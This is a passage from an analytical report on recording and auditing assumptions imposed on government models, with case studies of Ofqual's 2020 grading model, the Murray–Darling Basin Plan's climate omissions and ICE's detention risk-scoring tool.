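The Office for Statistics Regulation recommended that governments follow the Aqua Book and make clear who commissions a model (typically a minister) and who develops it (typically a team of officials). It also wanted commissioners to understand the assumptions and advise on whether they were acceptable. The Aqua Book's assumptions log, which records who made each assumption, why, and who signed it off, comes closest to exposing an imposed assumption. But the Aqua Book is guidance, not law, and departments check their own compliance. In 2022 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that departments still applied quality standards unevenly. The logs are also mostly internal, so outsiders have to know that one exists and ask for it.

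Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments fill in and publish a template for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. It covers the tool's owner, purpose, data, risks and role in the decision. The government made these records compulsory for its departments in February 2024, as a matter of policy and without a legal penalty. Compliance was slow, and MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, though more have appeared since. The template has space for officials to describe the alternatives they considered, which might have revealed Ofqual's rejected options, but it has no field for an assumption that a minister required.

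Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision, and must publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Departments must answer questions about who is accountable and whether the system's records identify the legal authority for deciding a person's case, but that authority is separate from the authority for the model's assumptions. Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, although systems above the lowest level also need a review by outside experts. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in use or on trial across the Canadian government, when the official portal held only a couple of dozen assessments. Not all of those tools require an assessment,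 so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance, but it suggests that the portal shows only a small part of what the government uses.

Of the four, only the EU's AI Act legally requires assumptions to be recorded. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for grading students, must write technical documentation that covers "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". They must also explain what the system is designed to optimise and which trade-offs they made. For most high-risk uses, including education, providers assess their own compliance. They must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to national authorities on request, but the public has no right to see it.

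There is little evidence yet on whether providers comply, because the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as grading. Companies that release new general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have had a similar duty since 2 August 2025 and must give their documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act might not have covered Ofqual's model even if England had still been in the EU, because it excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

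| | Aqua Book log | UK transparency record | Canadian assessment | EU technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the assumption | Yes | Not separately | Not separately | Yes |
| Names who required it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gives the reason for it | Yes | For the tool as a whole | For the tool as a whole | Yes |
| Shows the result without it | Not in the log itself | No | No | No |
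| Public by default | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An official could complete the two public documents truthfully without mentioning that a minister had fixed part of the model. Normally only insiders see the other two documents, which ask for assumptions.

### A minimal record

A short public record for each imposed assumption would fill this gap. It needs five fields: the assumption, who required it and under what authority, the evidence for it, the result without it, and a review date. The entries below show what Ofqual could have written about its use of schools' past results.

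| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | In each subject, a school's grades in 2020 will be distributed as in recent years, apart from changes in its pupils' earlier exam results. |
| Who required it | Ofqual, through its rules for exam boards. The minister's direction asked for standardised grades and a stable national distribution, but not for this method. |
| Evidence | Around 60% of grades exactly right in tests, if teachers rank pupils correctly. Few schools improve steadily from year to year. |
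| Result without it | With teachers' grades, 37.7% of A-level entries at A or above instead of 27.6%. About 281,000 grades would be higher and about 16,000 lower. |
| Review date | Mid-June 2020, when all the teachers' grades are in, and again before results day. |

MPs would have learned from the second field in June which assumption the minister had required and which the regulator had chosen. In November the committee was still unsure how closely the department and Ofqual had worked together on the model, and was waiting for the papers.

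The fourth field would probably have mattered most. In its letter of 6 August, Ofqual assured MPs that the vast majority of grades would be the same as the teachers' or within one grade of them. This was true of 96.4% of the final grades. But that figure includes the 35.6% of grades that the model lowered by exactly one, and a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. A figure of 281,000 lowered grades, released in June, would have been much harder to overlook.

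There is a precedent for showing decision-makers both versions of a model. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports interviews with 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. One, a contractor, built a score for a city's police to estimate the risk of knife crime among gang members. The contractor built the model with and without sensitive variables, compared their performance, and let the police decide which version was appropriate.

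The result of removing an assumption depends on what replaces it. Ofqual could have compared its model with the teachers' raw grades, or with a model that gave more weight to each pupil's own earlier results, as the Royal Statistical Society had suggested. The record should name the alternative, because an office that wants to defend an assumption can compare it with a bad alternative.

### Cost, box-ticking and unwritten instructions

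A large model may contain hundreds of assumptions, and filling in five fields for each would take up nearly all of officials' time. The record should therefore cover only those that someone in authority has fixed, usually a handful. The result without the assumption is the most expensive field to fill in. Ofqual already held the teachers' grades and needed only to count the differences, but FEMA would have to pay for new engineering studies to show how its flood zones would look under heavier rainfall. In such cases, an estimate for a few sample places, or a statement that nobody has calculated the result, would be better than leaving the field blank.

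Forms also encourage box-ticking. Canada's assessment takes 15% off a system's risk score if the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available marks. A system at 55% of the maximum risk would drop to about 47%, and from the third level of impact to the second, because of its own department's answers. A minimal record has no score to improve, and an outsider with the data can check a figure such as 281,000. But the evidence field is easier to fill with vague phrases, and a review date has little effect unless someone outside the office notices when it passes.

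The hardest cases are instructions that nobody writes down. Ofqual received its second direction on a Thursday. That Saturday, after clearing the text with the education department, it published its criteria for mock-exam appeals, then took them down at around 11 p.m. because, according to Halfon, they did not match what ministers wanted. The formal direction was public, but the ministerial wish that overrode Ofqual's reading of it was not. Officials who receive such a message may be reluctant to record it, particularly if the minister who sent it influences their careers.

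If a British minister wants to spend public money in a way that a department's most senior official cannot justify, the official can already ask for a written instruction, which the government normally publishes. The minister then answers for the decision. Analysts could have the same right when they are told to use an assumption they cannot justify. Any assumption without a named author could count as the responsibility of the senior official who approved the model, which would give that official a strong reason to ask for the instruction in writing. Neither rule would help with an assumption that nobody noticed, because nobody would record it.

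## The Murray–Darling Basin Plan and audits for missing assumptions

Outsiders have to look for the assumptions that officials leave unrecorded. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, did this for Australia's Murray–Darling Basin Plan, which limits how much water people may take from the country's largest river system. The commission found that the planners had relied on historical climate data and left out climate projections that the national science agency had advised them to use.

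### How the plan set its limits

The basin covers more than a million square kilometres across four states and the Australian Capital Territory. For decades, state governments let people take more water than the rivers could sustain. Parliament responded with the Water Act 2007, which requires a federal agency, the Murray–Darling Basin Authority, to set long-term average limits on the water people take from rivers and aquifers. The Australian Academy of Science's *AAS Basin Plan Review Submission* (2026) explains that the law requires these limits to reflect an "environmentally sustainable level of take". This is roughly the most that people can take without compromising important wetlands and other ecosystems. The Act also requires the authority to act on the best available scientific knowledge.

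The plan became law in 2012. The authority's staff chose well-known sites along the rivers, worked out the flows each one needed, and used river models to test how well different cuts in water use would supply them. The models used historical inflows from 1895 to 2009. The plan required people to take 2,750 gigalitres (GL, or billion litres) less water a year than before, a cut of about a fifth.

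Reusing the old inflows assumed stationarity, as FEMA's flood maps do, but here the danger was too little water. In 2008 CSIRO, the national science agency, had projected that the basin would have 11% less surface water by 2030 in its middle scenario, with a range from a large fall to a small rise. CSIRO expected the environment to bear most of the loss. For example, if a hypothetical river carries 1,000 GL in an average year and people take their limit of 450 GL, 550 GL is left in the river. If the flow falls by 11% and people still take 450 GL, 440 GL is left, which is 20% less. In practice states reduce allocations in dry years, so irrigators would share some of the loss.

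The authority's 2010 guide to the proposed plan allowed for a 3% reduction due to climate change, but the final plan dropped this allowance.

The models also assumed that dams, channels and operating rules would stay the same. Ministers from the basin's governments asked for a way to revise that assumption, and the plan gained an adjustment mechanism. The mechanism took 605 GL off the recovery target in return for promised engineering and operating projects, and provided for recovering another 450 GL through more efficient water use. Eleven years later, according to the South Australian Government's *Response to the Murray-Darling Basin Royal Commission Report* (2023), the projects were still incomplete and governments had recovered about 12 GL of the 450. The plan had no comparable mechanism for climate.

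### What the royal commission found

South Australia set up the Murray-Darling Basin Royal Commission in January 2018, after a television programme reported water theft upstream. The state is at the downstream end of the system and benefits from water that others leave in the river, so it had an interest in the result. The commissioner, barrister Bret Walker, delivered the report a year later.

InDaily's *Marshall Govt “capitulated” to Commonwealth, upstream states on Murray* (2019) quotes Walker's finding that the authority "completely ignored" climate projections when it set the limits. Michael West Media, an independent news site, quotes Walker calling this gross negligence because CSIRO had advised the authority in 2009 to include projections in its modelling.

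Walker's other main finding was that politics had determined the 2,750 GL figure. The authority's 2010 guide had put the necessary cut at between 3,856 GL, with a high risk of failing the environment, and 6,983 GL, with a low risk. David Bell, a former senior official of the authority, gave evidence about how the figure was reduced. Walker concluded that the board and senior managers had wanted a number beginning with a 2.

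Walker considered this unlawful because, as he read the Act, Parliament had already made the policy choice by requiring a sustainable level of take, and the authority's job was to estimate that level from environmental evidence alone. The authority had instead weighed environmental, social and economic effects together. The federal government's own lawyers had advised in 2010 that the Act allowed this, and a royal commission's opinion on the law is not binding. The finding on climate is stronger because it does not depend on this dispute. Even if the authority could consider the cost to farmers, it still had to use the best available science to estimate how much water there would be.

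### The authority's reply

The Murray–Darling Basin Authority defended itself in its *Submission to the South Australian Murray–Darling Basin Royal Commission* (2018). It said that its models were the best available, that experts often disagreed, and that no single objective method could produce the right answer for the basin. It also gave a technical reason for abandoning the 2010 range, which came from a fairly simple analysis of flows at the ends of the rivers. The later method looked at particular sites and assumed that managers would release environmental water when it would do the most good.

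Better-timed releases could achieve the same result with less water, so a lower figure does not prove interference. But managers could still have decided the range of acceptable answers beforehand, as alleged. Minutes and emails showing when each figure first appeared would help to settle whether they did.

The authority said that climate knowledge was constantly improving and that it could revise the plan later. After the report came out, the authority called Walker's key findings "reckless" and warned that they would set back progress, according to InDaily's *Damned authority slams “reckless” SA Royal Commission findings* (2019). In 2026, the authority's chief executive, Andrew McConville, still maintained that the plan had used the best evidence available at the time, Shepparton News reported.

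This reply is weak, because CSIRO's advice was already three years old when the plan became law, and waiting for better projections meant assuming no change in the meantime. The authority could have defended a small allowance, a large one or perhaps even none, but it needed to show how each would have affected the limits.

### Evidence that routine reviews could not reach

The commission's terms of reference covered the scientific basis of the plan, but routine reviews were narrower. The Productivity Commission (2023), a federal advisory body, had to assess progress towards implementing the plan, a task that takes the plan's limits as given. The authority published peer reviews of its models, and one panel reported no key weakness that would prevent the models' use "consistent with the requirements of the Basin Plan". But the plan was based on the historical climate, so a model could meet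 those requirements and still leave out climate change.

Walker could also question people in public. A Murray-Darling Basin Royal Commission (2018) transcript lists, among the witnesses for one week, two irrigators, an Aboriginal leader from the northern basin and Justin Brookes, a scientist who had co-written CSIRO's 2011 review of the sustainable level of take. Witnesses can add to a published review's conclusions by explaining what the client asked for and what the reviewers had no chance to examine. A commission can obtain documents and hire its own experts too. The authority acknowledged that it sometimes paid its peer reviewers, which is common practice but gives them a reason to answer only the question they were asked.

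The commission's powers were limited because it was a state inquiry into a federal agency. The federal government went to the High Court to keep its officials from testifying, as Utility Magazine's *The Murray Darling Basin Royal Commission Report* describes. Walker therefore relied on former staff, outside scientists and documents, and never heard the authority's serving officials explain their decisions.

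Walker also could not enforce the recommendations, which were addressed to South Australia. The state had to persuade the other governments. In its 2023 response, Richard Beasley, South Australia's Commissioner for the River Murray, wrote that no government had adopted any of the crucial recommendations. Beasley was hardly neutral, as he had been the commission's senior counsel.

### Climate in the 2026 review

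The Murray–Darling Basin Authority is now carrying out the first full review of the plan, as the Act requires. Its Discussion Paper, published on 5 February 2026, tests the limits against climate change. The climate evidence comes largely from CSIRO's *2025 Murray Darling Basin Sustainable Yields Report* (2025), which projects lower average river flows, particularly in the south.

Inside Water's *The Basin Plan review to test water limits against climate change* explains that the authority assesses each limit first under the plan as it now operates, then as it would operate once complete, and finally as it would operate under drier, median and wetter climates at 1.5°C and 2°C of global warming. The Academy of Science reports that, on the initial assessments, eight limits for rivers and three for groundwater may not be sustainable. Zara Lowien, head of the National Irrigators' Council, stressed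 in Country News' *MDBA launches review of Basin Plan* that most limits were meeting environmental outcomes.

Critics want the authority to consider climate when it sets the limits, as well as when it tests existing ones. A test can show that an old limit fails without showing what the new one should be. The South Australian Government (2026) asked for more modelling of whether recovering extra water would reduce the risks. The legal group Environmental Justice Australia argued in its *Submission to the Basin Plan Review* (2026) that the authority could not lawfully treat the 2012 limits as its starting point. In *We need to plan for what we fear*, hydrologists John, Horne and Culley (2026) called for the tests to go further, with stress tests of the rivers, because the effects of climate change are so uncertain.

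The authority was due to deliver its review to the federal government before the end of 2026. A separate review of the Water Act released an interim report on 5 November, and its final report is due in February 2027. *Water Act review* (Bulling, 2026) argues that the interim report does not adequately address the commission's findings or whether the existing limits leave enough water in the rivers.

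### Putting the missing factor back

The 2026 tests resemble a general audit method in which an auditor reruns a model with the excluded factor restored. The auditor first obtains the model and its inputs and reproduces the published result to confirm that the version is correct. The auditor then varies only the excluded factor over a plausible range and reports whether the decision would change. For the Basin Plan, this means keeping the 2012 limits, replacing the historical inflows with drier ones, and counting how often each wetland still gets the floods it needs.

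The rerun measures the effect of an omission only after someone has noticed it. It also assumes that the rest of the model still works once the factor is back. The Swiss LSTMs described earlier would not meet that condition because they hardly responded to extreme rain. River models in the basin may have a milder version of the problem. Tim Peterson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that, several years after the drought that ended in 2010, more than a third of the catchments they studied in south-eastern Australia were still producing less runoff than their earlier behaviour implied. For these catchments, a model fitted to the old relationship between rain and runoff would predict too much water even with the correct rainfall.

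### Sensitivity auditing

Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result most. The wider method that Andrea Saltelli and colleagues call sensitivity auditing also examines the choices people made before running the model. "Assumption hunting", which they recommended in their 2012 paper, is one of its seven rules. An auditor asks whether someone is using the model to persuade rather than to find out, whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and whether the model answers the question that matters. The rules also call for publishing the model, testing the influential assumptions before critics do, and varying assumptions jointly, since two may affect the result together when neither does alone.

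An auditor looking for imposed assumptions lists the model's assumptions, picks those with the most influence on the result, and asks who chose each one, when, on what evidence, what alternatives they rejected and who stood to gain. For the Basin Plan, the list would include the use of historical inflows and the 2,750 GL water recovery target. The auditor would try to find out why the 3% climate allowance was dropped between 2010 and 2012, and whether any manager named an acceptable figure before the models were run.

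The method depends on records and candour. It would have been hard to apply to the ChatGPT grant cancellations, where some of the officials' messages were automatically deleted. It also has no pass mark, so two competent auditors can disagree. A vested interest behind an assumption is a reason to test it, for example by rerunning the model, but does not show whether it is false.

### Comparing versions and checking outputs

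Some omissions happen when someone changes a working tool. To find them, an auditor compares the code, settings, thresholds and lists of options in every released version and runs the same test cases through each. The auditor then checks for written authorisation of every change that affects results. Changes without it deserve the most attention.

Comparing versions cannot reveal an assumption that was there from the first version, as stationarity was in the flood maps. It also misses changes made outside the software, such as a new instruction in the staff manual. Retraining a machine-learning model changes most of its numerical settings at once, so comparing the files reveals very little and the auditor has to rely on the test cases.

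Checking outputs needs much less access. The auditor counts how often each result permitted by the law or the manual has occurred, and looks for any that has stopped occurring. Suppose a tool may recommend approval, refusal or referral to a specialist, and used to refer 5% of cases. If that rate hadn't changed, the probability of seeing no referrals in the next 200 cases would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 30,000. After finding such a gap, the auditor would submit a case that plainly calls for a referral. This would quickly expose a change like the removal of the option to recommend release from the US immigration detention tool.

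Rare outputs are harder to check. If only 1 case in 1,000 had led to a referral, it would have taken about 3,000 cases without one before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5%. The check also misses outputs that were never included, and outputs that remain possible but have thresholds almost no case can meet. It works best when outputs are counted within small groups. A national count of England's 2020 exam grades would have found plenty of A* grades, and only a count for each school would have shown where the model had ruled them out.

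### Back-testing

An auditor can also compare a model's past predictions with what happened afterwards. Suppose an agency published the 100-year rainfall for 200 rain gauges 20 years ago. The auditor counts the years since then in which the heaviest rainfall at each gauge exceeded the published value. The record covers 200 × 20 = 4,000 station-years, each with a 1% chance of an exceedance if the estimates are right, so the auditor expects about 40. If the count is 70, then taken at face value, the "100-year" rainfall is now closer to a 57-year one.

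If the gauges were independent of one another, the standard deviation of the count would be

√(4,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 6.3.

Seventy would then be nearly five standard deviations above the expected number, and the probability of 70 or more would be about 1 in 100,000. But gauges are not independent, because one large storm can set records at dozens of them on the same day, so the 4,000 station-years contain much less information than 4,000 separate trials.

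The simplest correction is to treat the year as the unit. The auditor adds up the exceedances at all 200 gauges in each year, which gives 20 totals, and calculates the standard deviation *s* of those totals. The standard deviation of the 20-year count is then *s* × √20. The answer depends on how the 70 exceedances fall:

| How the 70 exceedances fall | Standard deviation of the count | How far 70 is above 40 |
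|---|---|---|
| Independent gauges (assumed) | 6.3 | 4.8 standard deviations |
| Between 1 and 6 in every year | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 30 in one year, 2 or 3 in each other year | 27.9 | 1.1 |

If the exceedances are spread over all the years, they are strong evidence that the published values are too low. If a single hurricane caused 30 of them, the other 19 years had 40, close to the 38 that the estimates imply. In that case the test is inconclusive and does not show that the estimates are right.

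More generally, if exceedances at pairs of gauges in the same year have an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 199ρ). With ρ at only 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two gauges, the factor is 3.3 and the standard deviation rises from 6.3 to about 21.

These corrections are still approximate. Wet years tend to come in runs, and 20 yearly totals are a small sample, especially when one makes up much of the sum, so a careful auditor would also simulate many 20-year periods with realistic storms. The benchmark of 40 is slightly too low, because values estimated from short records are on average exceeded more than 1% of the time even in an unchanging climate. The auditor must use only years after the agency made its estimates, because the agency used the earlier years to produce them.

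Back-tests miss changes that have not happened yet, and they can mislead over short periods. Several recent years in the Murray–Darling Basin were wet, so the plan's first decade is a poor test of limits meant for a drier climate. For some decisions, the relevant outcome can never be observed, such as what a cancelled grant would have produced.

### Who audits, and what they can see

Outsiders who have only a tool's published results can back-test them against later events and run some output checks. Auditors need the model and its data to rerun it, archived software to compare versions, and emails, minutes or witnesses to carry out a sensitivity audit. An auditor's access therefore largely determines which assumptions the audit can find.

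| Auditor | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general (US) | Records of their own department | The president can dismiss them |
| National audit offices | Records across government | Usually examine management, seldom rerun a model |
| Courts | Documents and testimony they order the parties to provide | Act only when someone sues |
| Royal commissions | Witnesses and documents within their government's power | Temporary, and can only recommend |
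| Academics and journalists | Whatever is public, leaked or released on request | Cannot compel anyone |

Inspectors general know their departments well, but they tend to audit against the department's own goals, as in the 2017 audit of FEMA's flood maps. Their independence has also weakened. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors.

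National audit offices have done most of the recent work on government AI. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in their system for predicting where crimes would occur. In the US, the Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their lists of AI uses. Auditors cannot test tools that are missing from such lists. The Australian National Audit Office found in February 2025 that about three quarters of the AI models the tax office was using lacked a completed data ethics assessment. These audits checked whether agencies had controls and paperwork, so an agency could pass even if its model rested on an assumption its minister had imposed.

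Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much access matters, although its software did simple arithmetic and was not AI. From 2015 the welfare agency estimated debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then correctly claimed benefits while out of work in the second, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so to owe money. Using the person's payslips would have removed the debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not declare it unlawful. A royal commission, which could compel federal officials to testify, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was illegal and that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

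Outsiders can audit a model well when the agency cooperates. In 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published a study of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city gave the reporters the model, and by changing one characteristic at a time, they showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. Few agencies release that much. Under Walker's recommendations, the basin authority would have to disclose all the modelling and decisions behind any new limits and submit them to peer review and public consultation. Academics could then run most of these checks without waiting for another commission.

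## The US immigration detention tool and the use of overrides

Auditors usually examine a tool years after an agency starts using it. The officials who use it every day could notice a bad assumption much sooner, and most agencies let them override its recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, let its officers override software that recommends whom to detain. In June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the software's possible recommendations. A simple check of the outputs would have shown that the software no longer recommended release, but officers overrode it only slightly more often than before, and releases fell by about half.

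### How the tool scores a person

While an immigration court decides whether to deport someone, ICE may release that person unless the law requires detention, as it does after certain convictions. Federal regulations call for an individual decision based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond. Since 2013, officers across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help make that decision. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published its scoring rules after a long legal fight over public records. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, had at first replied that it held no such documents.

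The program combines police and immigration records with answers from an interview. It looks for vulnerabilities such as serious illness or pregnancy, checks whether the law requires detention, and then calculates two scores. For danger to the public, the charge that brought the person to ICE adds between 2 and 7 points depending on its severity, and past convictions add more. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence adds 7, as many as murder, even without a conviction. For flight risk, the program adds points for signs of instability, such as having no stable address, and subtracts them for ties to the community. In the first version, the two scores led to these recommendations:

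| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond allowed |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond allowed |
| High flight risk | Detain, bond allowed | Detain, bond allowed | Detain, bond allowed |

Bond is a payment of at least $1,500 that lets a detainee leave. The tool's first version recommended detention without bond only for people whom the law required ICE to detain or who had returned after an earlier deportation. An officer then agreed or disagreed with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision and had to explain any override. When the tool left a case to the supervisor, it made no recommendation for the supervisor to override.

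Suppose ICE arrests a woman with no criminal record who lives with her daughter, a US citizen, in a house she has owned for years. Her danger score is 0. For flight risk, the first version of the program subtracts 1 point for living with close family, 1 for a settled address, 2 for a citizen child and 1 for owning the house. Her total of −5 is just low enough to count as low risk, so the program recommends release. If she rented the house, she would score −4 and a supervisor would decide. In early 2013, the program recommended release in only 0.8% of cases.

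### Overrides that changed the tool

At that time supervisors overrode the program in 25% of cases, mostly to be stricter. It recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, and supervisors imposed it on 76%. Some local offices refused bond to anyone with a drunk-driving charge, regardless of their score.

ICE treated these overrides as evidence that the program was wrong. In January 2014 it revised the scores and told its offices to expect fewer overrides. Drug possession became a moderate offence instead of a minor one, and the upper limit for low danger fell from 4 points to 3, so one recent conviction for possession now ruled out a recommendation of release. Other changes, such as giving more weight to family ties, were more lenient. Evans and Koulish found no sign in the documents that ICE had checked whether the people it released went on to abscond or commit crimes. The revised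 program may have predicted supervisors' decisions better without predicting risk any better.

Overrides also varied for reasons unrelated to the program. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examined 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the program. Officers disagreed more often with low risk ratings than with high ones. Their rate of disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached, although the program did not change in that time.

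In February 2015, ICE rewrote the flight-risk score to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities, which focused on recent arrivals. Entering without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and the program stopped recommending bond for anyone. Rosa would still be a low flight risk if she entered in 2010, but if she entered in March 2014, she would get 14 points, less 4 for her ties, and her total of 10 would make her a high risk. Whom to deport first is a policy choice, but a flight-risk score is an estimate of how likely someone is to abscond. Recent arrivals may well have weaker ties, but the score already counted ties separately.

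### The change of 5 June 2017

Under President Trump, ICE went further. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025), from 5 June 2017 the program could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed it to refer cases two-thirds less often, and it began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

ICE did not announce that it had removed the "release" recommendation from the program. Reuters reported the removal a year later, and the New York Civil Liberties Union quoted the report in a records request in July 2018. An ICE spokesman had confirmed the removal to Reuters but said that staff could override the program. By this account, officers were still making the decisions, so it matters how often they overrode the program.

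Hausman measured this with regression discontinuity in time, which compares cases decided just before a known date with cases decided just after it. The mix of people ICE arrests changes from month to month but is unlikely to jump overnight, so if decisions jump on the day the software changes, the software is the likely cause. ICE had broadened its arrests earlier in 2017, but that could not easily explain a sudden break in June. The method would, however, also pick up anything else ICE changed that day, such as an unpublished instruction to officers.

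Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, although the tool made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

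Because officers had already rejected most recommendations of release, the cut in referrals to supervisors may have mattered more than the removal of the release recommendation. Data from New York support this. Between 2014 and 2016, the program recommended release in 4% to 7% of cases there and referred 20% to 25% to supervisors. Hausman could not separate the effects of ICE's changes to the flight-risk scores from those of its changes to the recommendations, and had no data on nationality or race to show which groups the changes harmed.

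### The New York office and the lawsuit

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analysed more than 33,000 New York cases from 2013 to 2019. Among people whom the program itself rated low for both danger and flight risk, and whom the law allowed ICE to release, the office detained these shares without bond:

| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
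|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 35% | 76% | 61% | 86% | 96% | 96% |

The sharpest rise came in 2015, under Obama, when the program stopped recommending bond. After 2017, the program still rated people as low risk while recommending their detention. By then, referral to a supervisor also rarely led to release. In 2018 the program referred 440 people in New York to a supervisor, and the office let out only 52 people that year, one of them on bond.

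The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued in 2020. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that, according to their complaint, the office had released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3% afterwards. The Intercept reported that the office had departed from the program's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017, and that detainees never saw their risk ratings. Detainees could challenge their detention before an immigration judge, but often only after weeks in jail, and the judges did not see the ratings either.

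In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein wrote that ICE's main defence was that it had no policy of refusing release. He nonetheless ordered the office in March 2020 to return to individual decisions. *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a statement by the ACLU, which was on the plaintiffs' side, reports that an ICE official testified that autumn that the office had changed nothing of substance. The office was still using the 2017 version of the tool, which the plaintiffs say also rated many long-standing residents as high risks.

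The parties settled in March 2022, with ICE still denying that there had been such a policy. ICE agreed to train its officers, record their assessment of each person and report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The reports showed little change. Newsday gives the figures that Hellerstein cited in mid-2025, when the judge found the office in breach of the settlement:

| Period | Released | Given bond |
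|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the last period fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that started it. Hellerstein ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan and, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, extended the monitoring by a day for each day the breach continued.

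The latest clear evidence about the software is the testimony from 2020, and nothing since suggests that ICE has restored the "release" option. The software may also matter less now, because in July 2025 ICE told its staff to treat everyone who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention, which would leave officers no choice in those cases. Courts have disagreed about whether the law allows this.

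### Whether people correct algorithms

Many governments rely on human oversight to catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and reject good advice. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty tool look safe and by shifting the blame to front-line staff. ICE came close to shifting the blame in this way when it answered a question from Reuters about the software by pointing to the officers.

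The ICE evidence supports Green's conclusion but suggests a different cause. Officers disagreed with the program when they found it too lenient, but stopped once it was as strict as their managers wanted. Hausman suggests that officers may lack independence because their supervisors can reverse their decisions.

Judges, who are more independent, override algorithms far more often. Hausman cites one study in which judges setting bail overrode 12% of recommendations to release and over half of those to detain. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia overrode 57% of recommendations to divert offenders from prison and 27% of recommendations against diversion. But frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that giving judges a risk assessment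 did not make their bail decisions noticeably more accurate, and that the algorithm alone did worse than the judges.

People may also fail to notice a deliberately built-in bias. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were about as likely to follow a system designed to discriminate as one designed to be fair. Each participant saw individual recommendations, which rarely reveal a pattern across hundreds of decisions.

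### What oversight rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing the risks that migrants pose.

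The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 (April 2025) covers US agencies' own use of AI. AI is "high-impact" under the memo when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that fails these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

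In 2017, ICE already had much of the oversight these rules require. A trained officer reviewed every recommendation, a supervisor reviewed the officer's decision, and either could reject the recommendation. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority might have helped if a regulator had asked how often supervisors reversed releases. Its logging duties would also have preserved evidence, but neither set of rules requires agencies to count or publish overrides. Because ICE staff set the program's points by hand, the program may fall outside both sets of rules, as Ofqual's grading model might have fallen outside the AI Act.

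### Overriding a case and overriding an assumption

When an officer overrides a recommendation to detain someone, the override applies only to that person. The tool will still recommend detention for the next person with the same record, and an officer who wants to release them must again write an explanation and persuade a supervisor. Changing the recommendation for everyone with that record requires authority over the tool's rules.

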